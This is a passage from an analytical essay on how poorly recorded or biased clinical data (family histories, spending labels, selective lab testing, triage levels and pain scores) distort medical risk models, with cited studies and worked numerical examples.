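where history is 1 for people who reported an affected relative and 0 for everyone else, including those who didn't know. The other features include age, sex, weight, smoking, exercise and earlier bowel examinations. The race-adjusted model adds two terms:

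log-odds = a + b × history + d × Black + g × (history × Black) + c × other features

The coefficient d lets Black and White participants differ in risk when neither reports a history. The coefficient g lets a reported history count for more or less in Black participants than in White participants. The next table converts the fitted coefficients into odds relative to those of a White participant with no reported history and the same other features.

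| Participant | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no history reported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, history reported | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no history reported | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, history reported | 1.26 | 1.40 |

A reported family history of cancer raised a White participant's odds of cancer by 80% but hardly changed a Black participant's. The race-blind model must use one figure for both groups, and its estimate was a 26% increase. It predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among White participants. The race-adjusted model's predictions were closer for both groups.

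Adding race to the model barely improved how well it ranked people by risk. Zink and colleagues measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who gets cancer than to a random person who doesn't. For Black participants, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611, where 0.5 is chance. Adding race had a much larger effect on who counted as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-adjusted one, so a clinic that screened that half would invite more Black patients if it used race.

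### Why one coefficient misjudges the poorly recorded group

Two hypothetical groups each contain 10,000 people. In each group, 1,000 people have a close relative who has had cancer and a ten-year cancer risk of 4%, and the other 9,000 have a risk of 2%. The well-recorded group's files are all correct. In the poorly recorded group, 500 of the 1,000 real family histories are missing, and 500 people with no family history are recorded as having one.

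| On file | Actual risk, well-recorded group | Actual risk, poorly recorded group | Prediction from one model for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 4.00% | 3.00% | 3.50% |
| No history | 2.00% | 2.11% | 2.06% |

The single model gives a recorded history too little weight in the well-recorded group and too much in the other. It also assigns the same risk to people with an empty file in both groups, although their risk is slightly higher in the poorly recorded group. A model that includes group as an input can get the average risk right for people with and without a recorded history in each group. But it still can't identify the 500 people whose history is missing. Their predicted risk rises from 2.06% to 2.11%, and their actual risk is 4%.

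The example also casts doubt on Zink and colleagues' explanation, which emphasizes under-reporting. If the poorly recorded group had the 500 missing histories but no false ones, people with a recorded history would still have a 4% risk of cancer, nearly double the risk of those without one. The coefficient shrinks mostly because of false entries. Missing histories alone are therefore unlikely to explain why a reported history predicted cancer in White participants but not at all in Black participants. Many of the histories reported by Black participants may have been wrong, or family history may actually be a weaker predictor in this group. Chance may also have exaggerated the difference, because there were few cancers among people with a reported history.

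Missing histories also can't account for most of the 38% higher odds among Black participants who reported no family history. If a family history multiplies the odds by about 1.8, nearly half of those participants would need to have an affected close relative they hadn't reported to produce that difference. Zink and colleagues point to unequal screening, access to care and environment as further causes. Since 93% of the cohort reported no history, this difference probably accounts for most of the change in who was in the high-risk half.

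Their results held when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer or as a yes, added education, income and insurance, or changed the definition of the cancer outcome. I think the study is good evidence that including race improves this particular model, but weaker evidence that poorly recorded family histories are the main reason.

### When a zero can mean "unknown"

Hospital software can usually detect a missing laboratory result. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), laboratory results were available within three hours for 79% of Black patients and 85% of White patients, and the remaining patients had a visible gap in their records. A missing family history of cancer often leaves no such gap, because the record shows the same "no" as it would for a patient whose relatives never had cancer.

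Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out what this does to a linear model. They write the recorded feature as

x = z × ξ

where z is the true value and ξ is 1 if the value reaches the record and 0 if it gets lost. The probability of loss differs between groups. Under their assumptions, which include equal true distributions in both groups, every loss in either group pulls the feature's coefficient towards zero. The model shifts weight to other features that are correlated with the lost one. Everyone shares the weaker coefficient, including people with perfect records.

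With a high cut-off, the group that loses more information usually has too few people selected, because the lost values would have put some of its members above it. Exceptions can occur when the lost feature is negatively correlated with other signs of risk. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of visits to paediatricians and internists, which can both indicate poor health, though few people see both. In their experiments with census data on income and data on criminal reoffending, the group that lost more information was usually under-selected.

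The obvious repairs work badly here:

- Dropping the feature discards real differences along with the errors. When Akpinar and colleagues removed weekly working hours from the income model, it selected too many women as high earners, because women in the data worked fewer hours on average (35 against 40).
- Dropping everyone with a zero can recover the correct coefficients if the feature is a count. But the model will still meet false zeros when it makes predictions, and in one experiment the gap between groups grew. With a yes-or-no feature such as family history, this repair fails immediately, because only people with a "yes" remain and the model has nobody to compare them with.
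- Multiple imputation has to treat every zero as missing, including the true ones. In the reoffending data this overshot, and the group with the poorer records went from under-selected to over-selected.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a repair in two steps. While training, they replace the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction with

corrected penalty = (1/m) × penalty using x − ((1 − m)/m) × penalty using 0

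where m is the share of values that reach the record. Averaged over the random losses, this equals the penalty the model would have received on the true data. Then, when predicting, they replace each zero with the average true value among people who have a zero on file. In the version of the example with only missing histories, 500 of the 9,500 people with an empty file have an affected relative, so the replacement is 500/9,500, or 0.053. The predicted risk becomes 2% + 0.053 × 2 percentage points = 2.11%, which is the correct average.

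In the reoffending data, this shrank the gap between groups considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. But Akpinar and colleagues had created the missing values by deleting data at random within a group, and their estimate of m assumes that values go missing this way. Families that hide a cancer are not a random sample of families. The method also corrects only for missing values, not false ones, so the mother's cousin who was recorded as an aunt would still be recorded as one. Where m differs by race, the correction requires the patient's race, which makes it a form of race adjustment.

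### The dispute over race adjustment

One argument for removing race from medical formulas is that its use has delayed care for Black patients. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how older kidney formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than White patients with the same blood test result, which delayed their access to transplants. Many doctors also object in principle. A race coefficient can make social disadvantage look biological. In a letter quoted in its *Health Equity*, the American Medical Association wrote that racial categories have social and political origins, and that belonging to one does not in itself make a person more likely to fall ill or die.

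Recorded race is also unreliable. According to *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, it is more likely to be wrong for non-White patients in American administrative databases. Some of the categories are also crude. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that, in a widely used set of lung function data, investigators assigned everyone at certain study sites to the same racial category. A race adjustment meant to correct for another unequally recorded feature therefore depends on race data that are themselves unequally recorded.

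Removing race from clinical tools has become more common. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that obstetrics and kidney medicine had moved quickly to do so by 2021, and that American and European lung specialists endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023. In *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (Undark, 2026), a physician welcomes the race-neutral PREVENT equations for heart disease, which became standard in March 2026. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are making the same change.

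Zink and colleagues reply that removing race works well only if the remaining features are equally informative for everyone. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) criticize race correction but agree that deleting race is not enough when the data reflect past bias.

In a larger study of 931,186 women, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps to decide how often women have mammograms. Among Black women screened every year, the reduced model predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the removal lowered the share classed as being at intermediate or high risk from 75.3% to 47.5%. For Asian women, the share rose from 6.1%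 to 16.7%.

The original model also has a drawback. It put 58.5% of all Black women in the intermediate and high categories, compared with 24.1% for the reduced model. Most of the women in these categories will never develop advanced cancer, but they may have extra scans, false alarms and biopsies. Including race mainly raised the predicted risk of Black women as a group. It did not help the model rank them against each other, since the AUC among Black women was 0.653 with race and 0.656 without.

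Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking whether an adjustment raises or lowers patients' estimated risk and how that affects their care. The kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, while the cancer adjustments make them look more at risk and lead to more screening. Neither side's best example settles whether the other side's formula should include race. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race in a model, as federal requirements narrow.

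### Collecting better histories

The Doris Duke Foundation's *When Bias Looks Like Precision* argues for finding out what race was standing in for and measuring that directly. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that, for lung function, better measurement replaced a good part of what race contributed, but not all of it. In a British dataset, adding race to a model that included height cut the average error for Black people by 47%. Once the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status, adding race cut the error by 25%. In an American survey, the reduction fell from 30% to 11%.

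Measuring family history directly means asking more people about it and asking them better questions. It is the only repair discussed here that could find the 500 people in the example whose histories are missing. Zink and colleagues also favour it, and regard race adjustment as a way of coping with existing data. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues suggest staff training and prompts during appointments. Online forms that let patients enter their own histories tend to make files more complete, but the records of people without good internet access could fall further behind. Appointments with an interpreter may need extra time, because staff may ask less in them.

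Harris and colleagues cite a study in Cincinnati in which asking several members of a family identified 7% to 13% more people with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease than asking one. They also mention offering genetic evaluation to everyone, so that selection would not depend on recorded family history. So far, few health systems do this outside research.

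## Spending and laboratory tests as measures of illness

American health systems run *care management programmes* for people with complex illnesses. Patients in these programmes get a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to pick the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. They commonly use the amount spent on a patient's care as the measure of how ill the patient is.

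Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools. Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, but the researchers had this one's inputs, scores and label. They looked at 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider whether to enrol those above the 55th.

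At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

These measures of illness also come from hospital records, whose quality may differ by race. A chronic condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their conditions, and the true gap may be larger than the recorded one. However, Black patients also made more emergency visits. Blood results could exaggerate the gap, because only tested patients have them and doctors may have tested Black patients only when they looked sicker. Selective testing is less likely to explain the difference in blood pressure,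 because clinics measure it routinely.

To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated the swap until the two were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match that, because the swaps use the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

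### Accurate about spending, wrong about illness

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked its calibration against spending would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But spending relates to illness differently in the two groups. Annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower than on white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Average spending on them was 12% higher, but they had 58% more active conditions.

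Suppose, as a simplified example, that spending followed these two formulas exactly:

White patients: spending = $2,000 × number of conditions

Black patients: spending = $2,000 × number of conditions − $1,800

An algorithm that predicted every patient's spending exactly and used a cut-off of $8,000 would select White patients with at least 4 conditions, while Black patients would need 4.9 on average. More accurate spending predictions could not close this gap, because the predictions would already be perfect.

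Adding race as a feature could worsen the bias, because the algorithm could then learn that Black patients cost less than other patients with the same claims. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl warn in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (2024) that fitting a separate model to each group can have the same effect when the label is a biased proxy.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients may contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Their own data can't separate these causes.

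One defence of the spending label is that the programme is partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the label a reasonable choice, but they point out that such programmes increase spending on primary care and mainly prevent crises that lead to hospital stays. Both they and the manufacturer assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The study didn't test this assumption, which could be wrong for people too ill for better coordination to help.

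### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three algorithms that differed only in the label and did not use race. They trained each on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest. "Avoidable" spending is spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
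|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7%. The group's share of total spending fell by about a quarter, but its share of avoidable spending, which the programme has a better chance of reducing, was almost as high as before. I think 26.7% is a more realistic guide than 46.5% to what a new label could achieve at this hospital, because an algorithm actually produced it.

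Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a label that combined illness with spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this reduction was to be expected, because the new label included the kind of illness measure they used to judge it. Still, the company could change the label while keeping the same patients, features and training method.

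The researchers planned to keep working with the company, unpaid, to get a better label into later versions. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, they also offered free help removing bias from other health care algorithms. Because these products are proprietary, outsiders can't easily check which labels they use today. At least one large health system scores its primary care patients by their risk of needing acute hospital care rather than by their likely cost. This label also depends on access to care. People who can't get a clinic appointment may end up in the emergency department with problems a clinic could have treated, so their hospital visits may overstate how ill they are compared with other patients.

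### Patients whom nobody tested

A laboratory result also exists only if a patient received care. Many models use these results to define the illness they predict, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers often record untested patients as healthy, so a "no" can mean "unknown", as it can for family history. The usual justification is that a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else, and that tested patients may be a small minority.

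Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. In each group, 200 people have clear signs of illness, and 80 of them are ill. The other 800 have faint signs, and 20 of them are ill. The groups differ only in how often doctors test them.

| | Well-tested group | Under-tested group |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, of those with clear signs | 90% | 60% |
| Tested, of those with faint signs | 50% | 20% |
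| People tested | 580 | 280 |
| Positive results | 82 | 52 |
| Positive results as a share of everyone | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| Positive results as a share of those tested | 14.1% | 18.6% |

Although the true rate of illness is 10% in both groups, the under-tested group looks healthier than the other if a developer records untested people as healthy, and sicker if the developer drops them from the data.

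At each level of signs, the illness rate among tested people matches the rate among everyone: in both groups, 40% of those with clear signs and 2.5% of those with faint signs are ill. A model trained only on tested people, with signs as a feature, would therefore predict risk correctly for everyone. This works only because the doctors in the example choose whom to test by signs and group alone. If their choices also depended on something related to the illness but missing from the record, the tested patients would no longer represent untested patients with the same signs.

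### When unequal testing harms a model

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, distinguish *disparate censorship*, in which doctors test one group at a lower overall rate, from *undertesting*, in which they test one group less than another at the same level of risk. A sicker group needs more tests, so it can be undertested even when both groups have the same overall testing rate.

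The researchers asked when these patterns make a model rank patients less well in one group, if developers enter the untested as healthy. They compared the AUC within each group. They also compared how often an ill person from one group gets a higher score than a healthy person from the other, and the reverse. The answer depends on how the groups differ:

- If the groups have the same mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk, unequal testing creates no gap in ranking.
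- If the mix of features differs but the same features still carry the same risk, there is no gap as long as any undertesting falls on the lower-risk group. The proof offers no such assurance when it falls on the higher-risk group. It also assumes that doctors test everyone above some level of risk, plus a few others at random, and that the features perfectly separate the ill from the healthy, which they rarely do in practice.
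- If the same features carry different risks, unequal testing can contribute to a gap. This may happen with heart attacks, whose symptoms can differ between women and men.

The numerical example belongs to the first case. A model that doesn't know people's group and counts untested people as healthy predicts a risk of 30% for those with clear signs and 0.9% for those with faint ones. It ranks people equally well in both groups, but all its predictions are too low. A clinic that treated people with a predicted risk above 35% would treat nobody, although the actual risk for those with clear signs is 40%. If the model knew people's group, it would predict a risk of 36% for those with clear signs in the well-tested group and 24% for those in the other group, so the clinic would treat only people with clear signs in the well-tested group.

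Undertesting makes the labels wrong only if it misses people who are ill. If the additional tests in the better-tested group all come back negative, the labels are correct in both groups. But when undertesting does miss illness, a model trained on those labels can perpetuate the undertesting. Patients with falsely low risk scores may get fewer tests, and the next model will learn from their records.

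### Testing in two emergency departments

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined 336,824 emergency visits to a Boston hospital and 541,310 to one in Michigan. A simple comparison would mislead because the White patients were typically nine years older than the Black patients. The researchers therefore paired Black patients' visits with White patients' visits at the same hospital, matching exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a rating of urgency, usually given by a nurse on arrival). The pairs contained 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

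The table shows how often the matched patients had four of the tests. A metabolic panel measures things such as blood sugar and kidney function, a blood culture tests for bacteria, and troponin is a sign of heart muscle damage. Each difference is the White rate minus the Black rate, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Test | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
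|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, so differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. Nurses may also give Black and White patients different triage scores, but the results were similar when the researchers left the score out of the matching. For three other tests, including the arterial blood gas test, they found no difference that was statistically significant at both hospitals. In the intensive care data on oximeters, by contrast, staff had drawn arterial blood from Black patients half as often, but that comparison did not use this kind of matching.

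The remaining gaps are small. Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures than their White matches. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, counting untested patients as uninfected would leave a model's training labels with about 8% too few infections among Black patients. The true shortfall is probably smaller, since doctors tend to skip tests they expect to be negative. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues argue that even small gaps could have wide effects because so many diagnoses depend on these tests. They couldn't measure the effect on a model because they had no true diagnoses for the untested patients.

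### Too few tests or too many?

A difference in testing doesn't show which group gets the right amount. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps could reflect either under-testing or over-testing. For example, Black patients may miss useful blood counts, or White patients may get unnecessary ones.

Black patients may receive more troponin tests because doctors over-test them, under-test White patients, or respond correctly to a difference in risk. The matching didn't include medical history, and in Obermeyer and colleagues' sample 44% of Black patients had high blood pressure, compared with 29% of White patients. If Black patients in these emergency departments also have more existing illness, some of the additional troponin tests are justified. For the same reason, the gap in blood count testing may understate how much Black patients are under-tested.

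Researchers could look at how often the tests come back positive. If doctors wait until Black patients look sicker before testing them, those patients' tests should be positive more often, as in the under-tested group in the example (18.6%, compared with 14.1%). But a group with more severely ill patients will also have a higher rate of positive tests, even if doctors treat everyone alike. Tests that one doctor would order and another would skip are more informative. Researchers can study these tests by comparing similar patients who happened to see doctors with different testing habits. If the patients of doctors who test more have many more tests but hardly any more diagnoses, the additional tests were probably unnecessary.

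Researchers could also follow the untested patients. If untested Black patients later have more heart attacks than untested White patients with the same symptoms, doctors probably tested too few Black patients. Deaths are better evidence than return visits, which depend on access to care. The most convincing evidence would come from testing a random sample of patients regardless of what their doctors ordered. The American health survey that tested everyone for diabetes did something similar. In emergency departments, this would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify for invasive tests.

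### Learning from the tests that doctors ordered

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose estimating the missing results instead of entering them as zeros. Their method first trains a model on the tested patients. A second model estimates how likely doctors are to test someone with given features from a given group. The first model then fills in each missing result with its own predicted probability and retrains on everyone, over and over until the predictions settle. At each round it minimizes

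penalty(Q, p) + Q × penalty(recorded result, p × t)

where p is the new prediction, t is the estimated chance of a test, and Q is the test result or, for an untested patient, the previous prediction. The penalty grows as its two arguments move apart.

The second term lowers the prediction for untested patients, especially for the kinds of patients whom doctors usually test. If the previous prediction was 40%, one round by itself lowers it to about 30% when the chance of a test is 90%, but only to 38% when the chance is 20%. This counteracts the usual bias, which makes rarely tested patients look healthier than often tested ones. In simulations, and in a sepsis task with real patients but simulated testing decisions, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering the overall AUC. The method can't learn about patients whom doctors never test, and it assumes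 that the features capture everything that affects both the illness and the decision to test.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that a model can fail badly when doctors have information it lacks. They used electrocardiograms from an American emergency department. To confirm a blocked artery, doctors usually have to thread a tube into the heart's arteries, which they do for only some patients. The researchers trained three models on those patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among patients who had the procedure, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients who had neither the procedure nor a stress test, the models ranked the risk of a major cardiac event in the next 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478.

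Suppose, for example, that 5% of patients have a heart problem that doesn't show on an ECG. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, another 30% have a heart problem that does show. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, chest pain or a blood result leads them to test 90% of patients with the hidden problem, but they test only 5% of the others.

| ECG | Ill, among tested patients | Ill, among untested patients |
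|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49% | 0.6% |
| Abnormal | 35% | 35% |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will learn that a normal ECG indicates higher risk than an abnormal one, which is wrong for untested patients.

Choosing a different label helped when Schubert and colleagues trained other models on 19,955 ECGs from a Chinese hospital where every patient had had the invasive test. Models trained to predict specific types of heart attack still had an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested American patients. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310, and one for all these conditions together scored 0.517, close to chance. In the researchers' simulations, weights based on everything the doctors knew prevented the reversal, but giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested ones did not.

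Cardiac events are an imperfect check for missed blockages, because not every missed blockage causes an event and some events have other causes. Schubert and colleagues didn't break their results down by race or sex. But if doctors rely on symptoms more for one group than for another, the same mechanism could make a model less accurate for that group.

Unequal testing also makes models harder to evaluate. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates how well a model trained in one hospital would perform in three others where results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. In simulations where older patients had higher risk but fewer recorded results, its method had the least bias of those compared. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against judging fairness only among people whose outcomes are visible, because a decision-maker can make the selected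 members of two groups look alike without making the groups equal. The paper therefore uses predicted outcomes for everyone else.

How much anyone can conclude depends on what they assume about the missing results. Without any assumption, the true rate of illness in the under-tested group of the first example could be anywhere from 5.2%, if all 720 untested people are healthy, to 77.2%, if all are ill. For the well-tested group, the range is 8.2% to 50.2%. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove that it is still sometimes possible to find an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing results would have been. They measure fairness by how similar the groups' selection rates are, and have not yet applied the method to real data. They can give more precise answers by assuming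 that, among people with the same recorded features, those with and without results are equally likely to be ill, but that assumption is false in the ECG example.

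## Nurses' triage levels and pain scores

In emergency departments, a triage nurse sorts patients by urgency soon after they arrive. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. *Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index*, from an older official handbook, sets out the steps. The nurse assigns level 1 to patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 to those who are at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates from experience how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or injected drugs. Patients who need several get level 3, those who need one get level 4, and those who need none get level 5.

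Patients rate their own pain, usually from 0 to 10, but the nurse decides whether to ask for a rating, whether to record it, and whether the pain is severe enough for level 2. The recorded score also depends on whether the nurse enters the patient's rating or their own. In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, patients at triage rated their pain at 9.1 on average, and nurses rated the same patients' pain at 7.6.

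Triage levels and pain scores can both serve as features or labels in a model. Researchers have used pain reports as labels, for example, by training software to predict them from knee X-rays. Neither measure has a good reference standard. No blood test measures pain, and Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* that triage has no gold standard either.

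### Checking the level against later care

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, used the care that patients later received as a substitute. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. A group of emergency doctors and nurses agreed on the definitions in the table. "Critical treatment" includes life-saving treatment, certain drugs and help with breathing.

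| Nurse's level | Under-triaged if the patient had | Over-triaged if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical treatment |
| 2 | Life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | Any critical treatment | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | Two or more kinds of resource, any listed treatment, or admission | No resources |
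| 5 | Any resource, any listed treatment, or admission | – |

By these definitions, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. They assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment.

Nurses under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients' visits. They also over-triaged Black patients more often (34.6% versus 26.0%). After adjustment for age, vital signs, existing illness, hospital and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. Black men had a 41% higher risk of under-triage than White women. Because both errors were more common for Black patients, their triage levels seem to be noisier, not just too low.

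Later care is an imperfect check on triage levels, because staff decide who gets it. In the matched emergency visits in Boston and Michigan, Black patients received slightly fewer blood counts and metabolic panels than White patients. If the same happened in California, some Black patients would count as over-triaged only because nobody ordered their tests, and some under-triaged Black patients would count as correctly triaged. The true gap in under-triage could then be larger than 18.5%.

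The definitions also handle pain badly. Suppose a nurse gives a woman level 2 for severe pain, as the rules allow, and she goes home after one painkiller injection. She counts as over-triaged because she used only one kind of resource. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that pain and distress are hard to capture. Women in their data had a 19% lower risk of under-triage than men, but this is weak evidence of whether nurses take women's pain seriously enough.

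The racial gap doesn't appear everywhere. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 74,564 behavioural health visits. Under-triage was almost equally common among Black and White children (8.3% and 8.5%). It was more common among families who preferred Spanish than among those who preferred English (10.4% and 8.3%), but in Sax and colleagues' adult data, patients whose first language wasn't English had a slightly lower risk of under-triage than English speakers.

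### Women's pain

*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits et al., 2024) analysed 21,851 discharge notes of patients who came to emergency departments in Israel and the United States with pain. Nurses were 10% less likely to record a pain score for women than for men. Doctors of both sexes prescribed painkillers less often to women than to men, even after adjustment for the reported score and many other facts about the patient, doctor and department. Women also spent 30 minutes longer in the department than men.

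A missing pain score leaves a visible gap in the file, unlike most missing family histories, but a developer still has to handle it. Dropping patients without a score removes more women than men, and filling the gap with an average score makes severe pain look moderate.

Patients can also be treated unequally when their records are equally complete. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first painkiller, although triage levels and pain scores hardly differed by sex. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain*, women waited 13% longer than men after adjustment for triage level and first pain score, but the difference was not significant among younger adults. A model trained to predict who gets a painkiller, or how soon,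 could learn these differences even if the triage levels were fair.

### Different judgement or different reporting?

Clinicians may judge women's pain differently from men's, or women may describe the same pain differently. We can't tell which explanation is right from hospital records alone, even after adjusting for the pain score. Suppose women say 8 for a pain that men would call 7. A doctor who treats a woman's 8 like a man's 7 is treating equal pain equally, but the adjusted comparison would show that women get less treatment than men with the same score. *Feelings of Patients Admitted to the Emergency Department* found that women reported more pain than men on arrival, though their pain may have been worse.

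Many studies of medical records show differences between groups without evidence of bias. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a review by Perets, Stagno and colleagues, excluded 45 papers for this reason at the last stage of screening.

An experiment can hold the patient's report fixed. Guzikevits and colleagues gave 109 nurses a written case. According to Healio's *women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024), the patient had back pain and rated it 9 out of 10, and the text was identical except for the patient's sex. The nurses judged the pain to be less intense when the patient was a woman. The patient's way of speaking can't explain this difference, because the nurses only read the case.

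The experiment shows that nurses judge the same report differently for women and men, but not that they are wrong to do so. If women did give higher numbers than men for the same pain, some discount would be accurate. Nobody has a reference standard that could settle this, and a nurse who discounts every woman's score will undertreat those who don't exaggerate. It is also uncertain how well answers about a written case predict how nurses treat real patients. The hospital data show a gap in real care but don't identify its cause. Combined with the experiment, which isolates the effect of nurses' judgement in written cases, they make a reasonably strong case that judgement explains part of the gap.

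### Models that copy the nurses

The easiest label to get for training a triage model is the level the nurse entered. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a language model on these levels from more than 140,000 visits to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital, to find out what it would learn about patients' sex. The trained model agreed with the nurses about as well as triage experts agree with each other. The researchers then had another language model change the patient's sex in each record while keeping the medical facts the same, and compared the predicted levels for the two versions.

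The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. In MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, the difference was 2.2 points. Far more predictions changed in total (8.4% of pairs in Bordeaux and 28.2% in Boston), but most of the changes cancelled out. Some had little to do with sex, since changes to the notes alone made predictions more urgent on balance whichever way the researchers swapped the sex.

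In Bordeaux, the asymmetry was concentrated in patients triaged by female nurses and was close to zero in those triaged by male nurses. Guerra-Adames and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reproduced real patterns in the records. An earlier analysis, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), also found a larger asymmetry with female nurses and with higher reported pain, and a smaller one with more experienced nurses.

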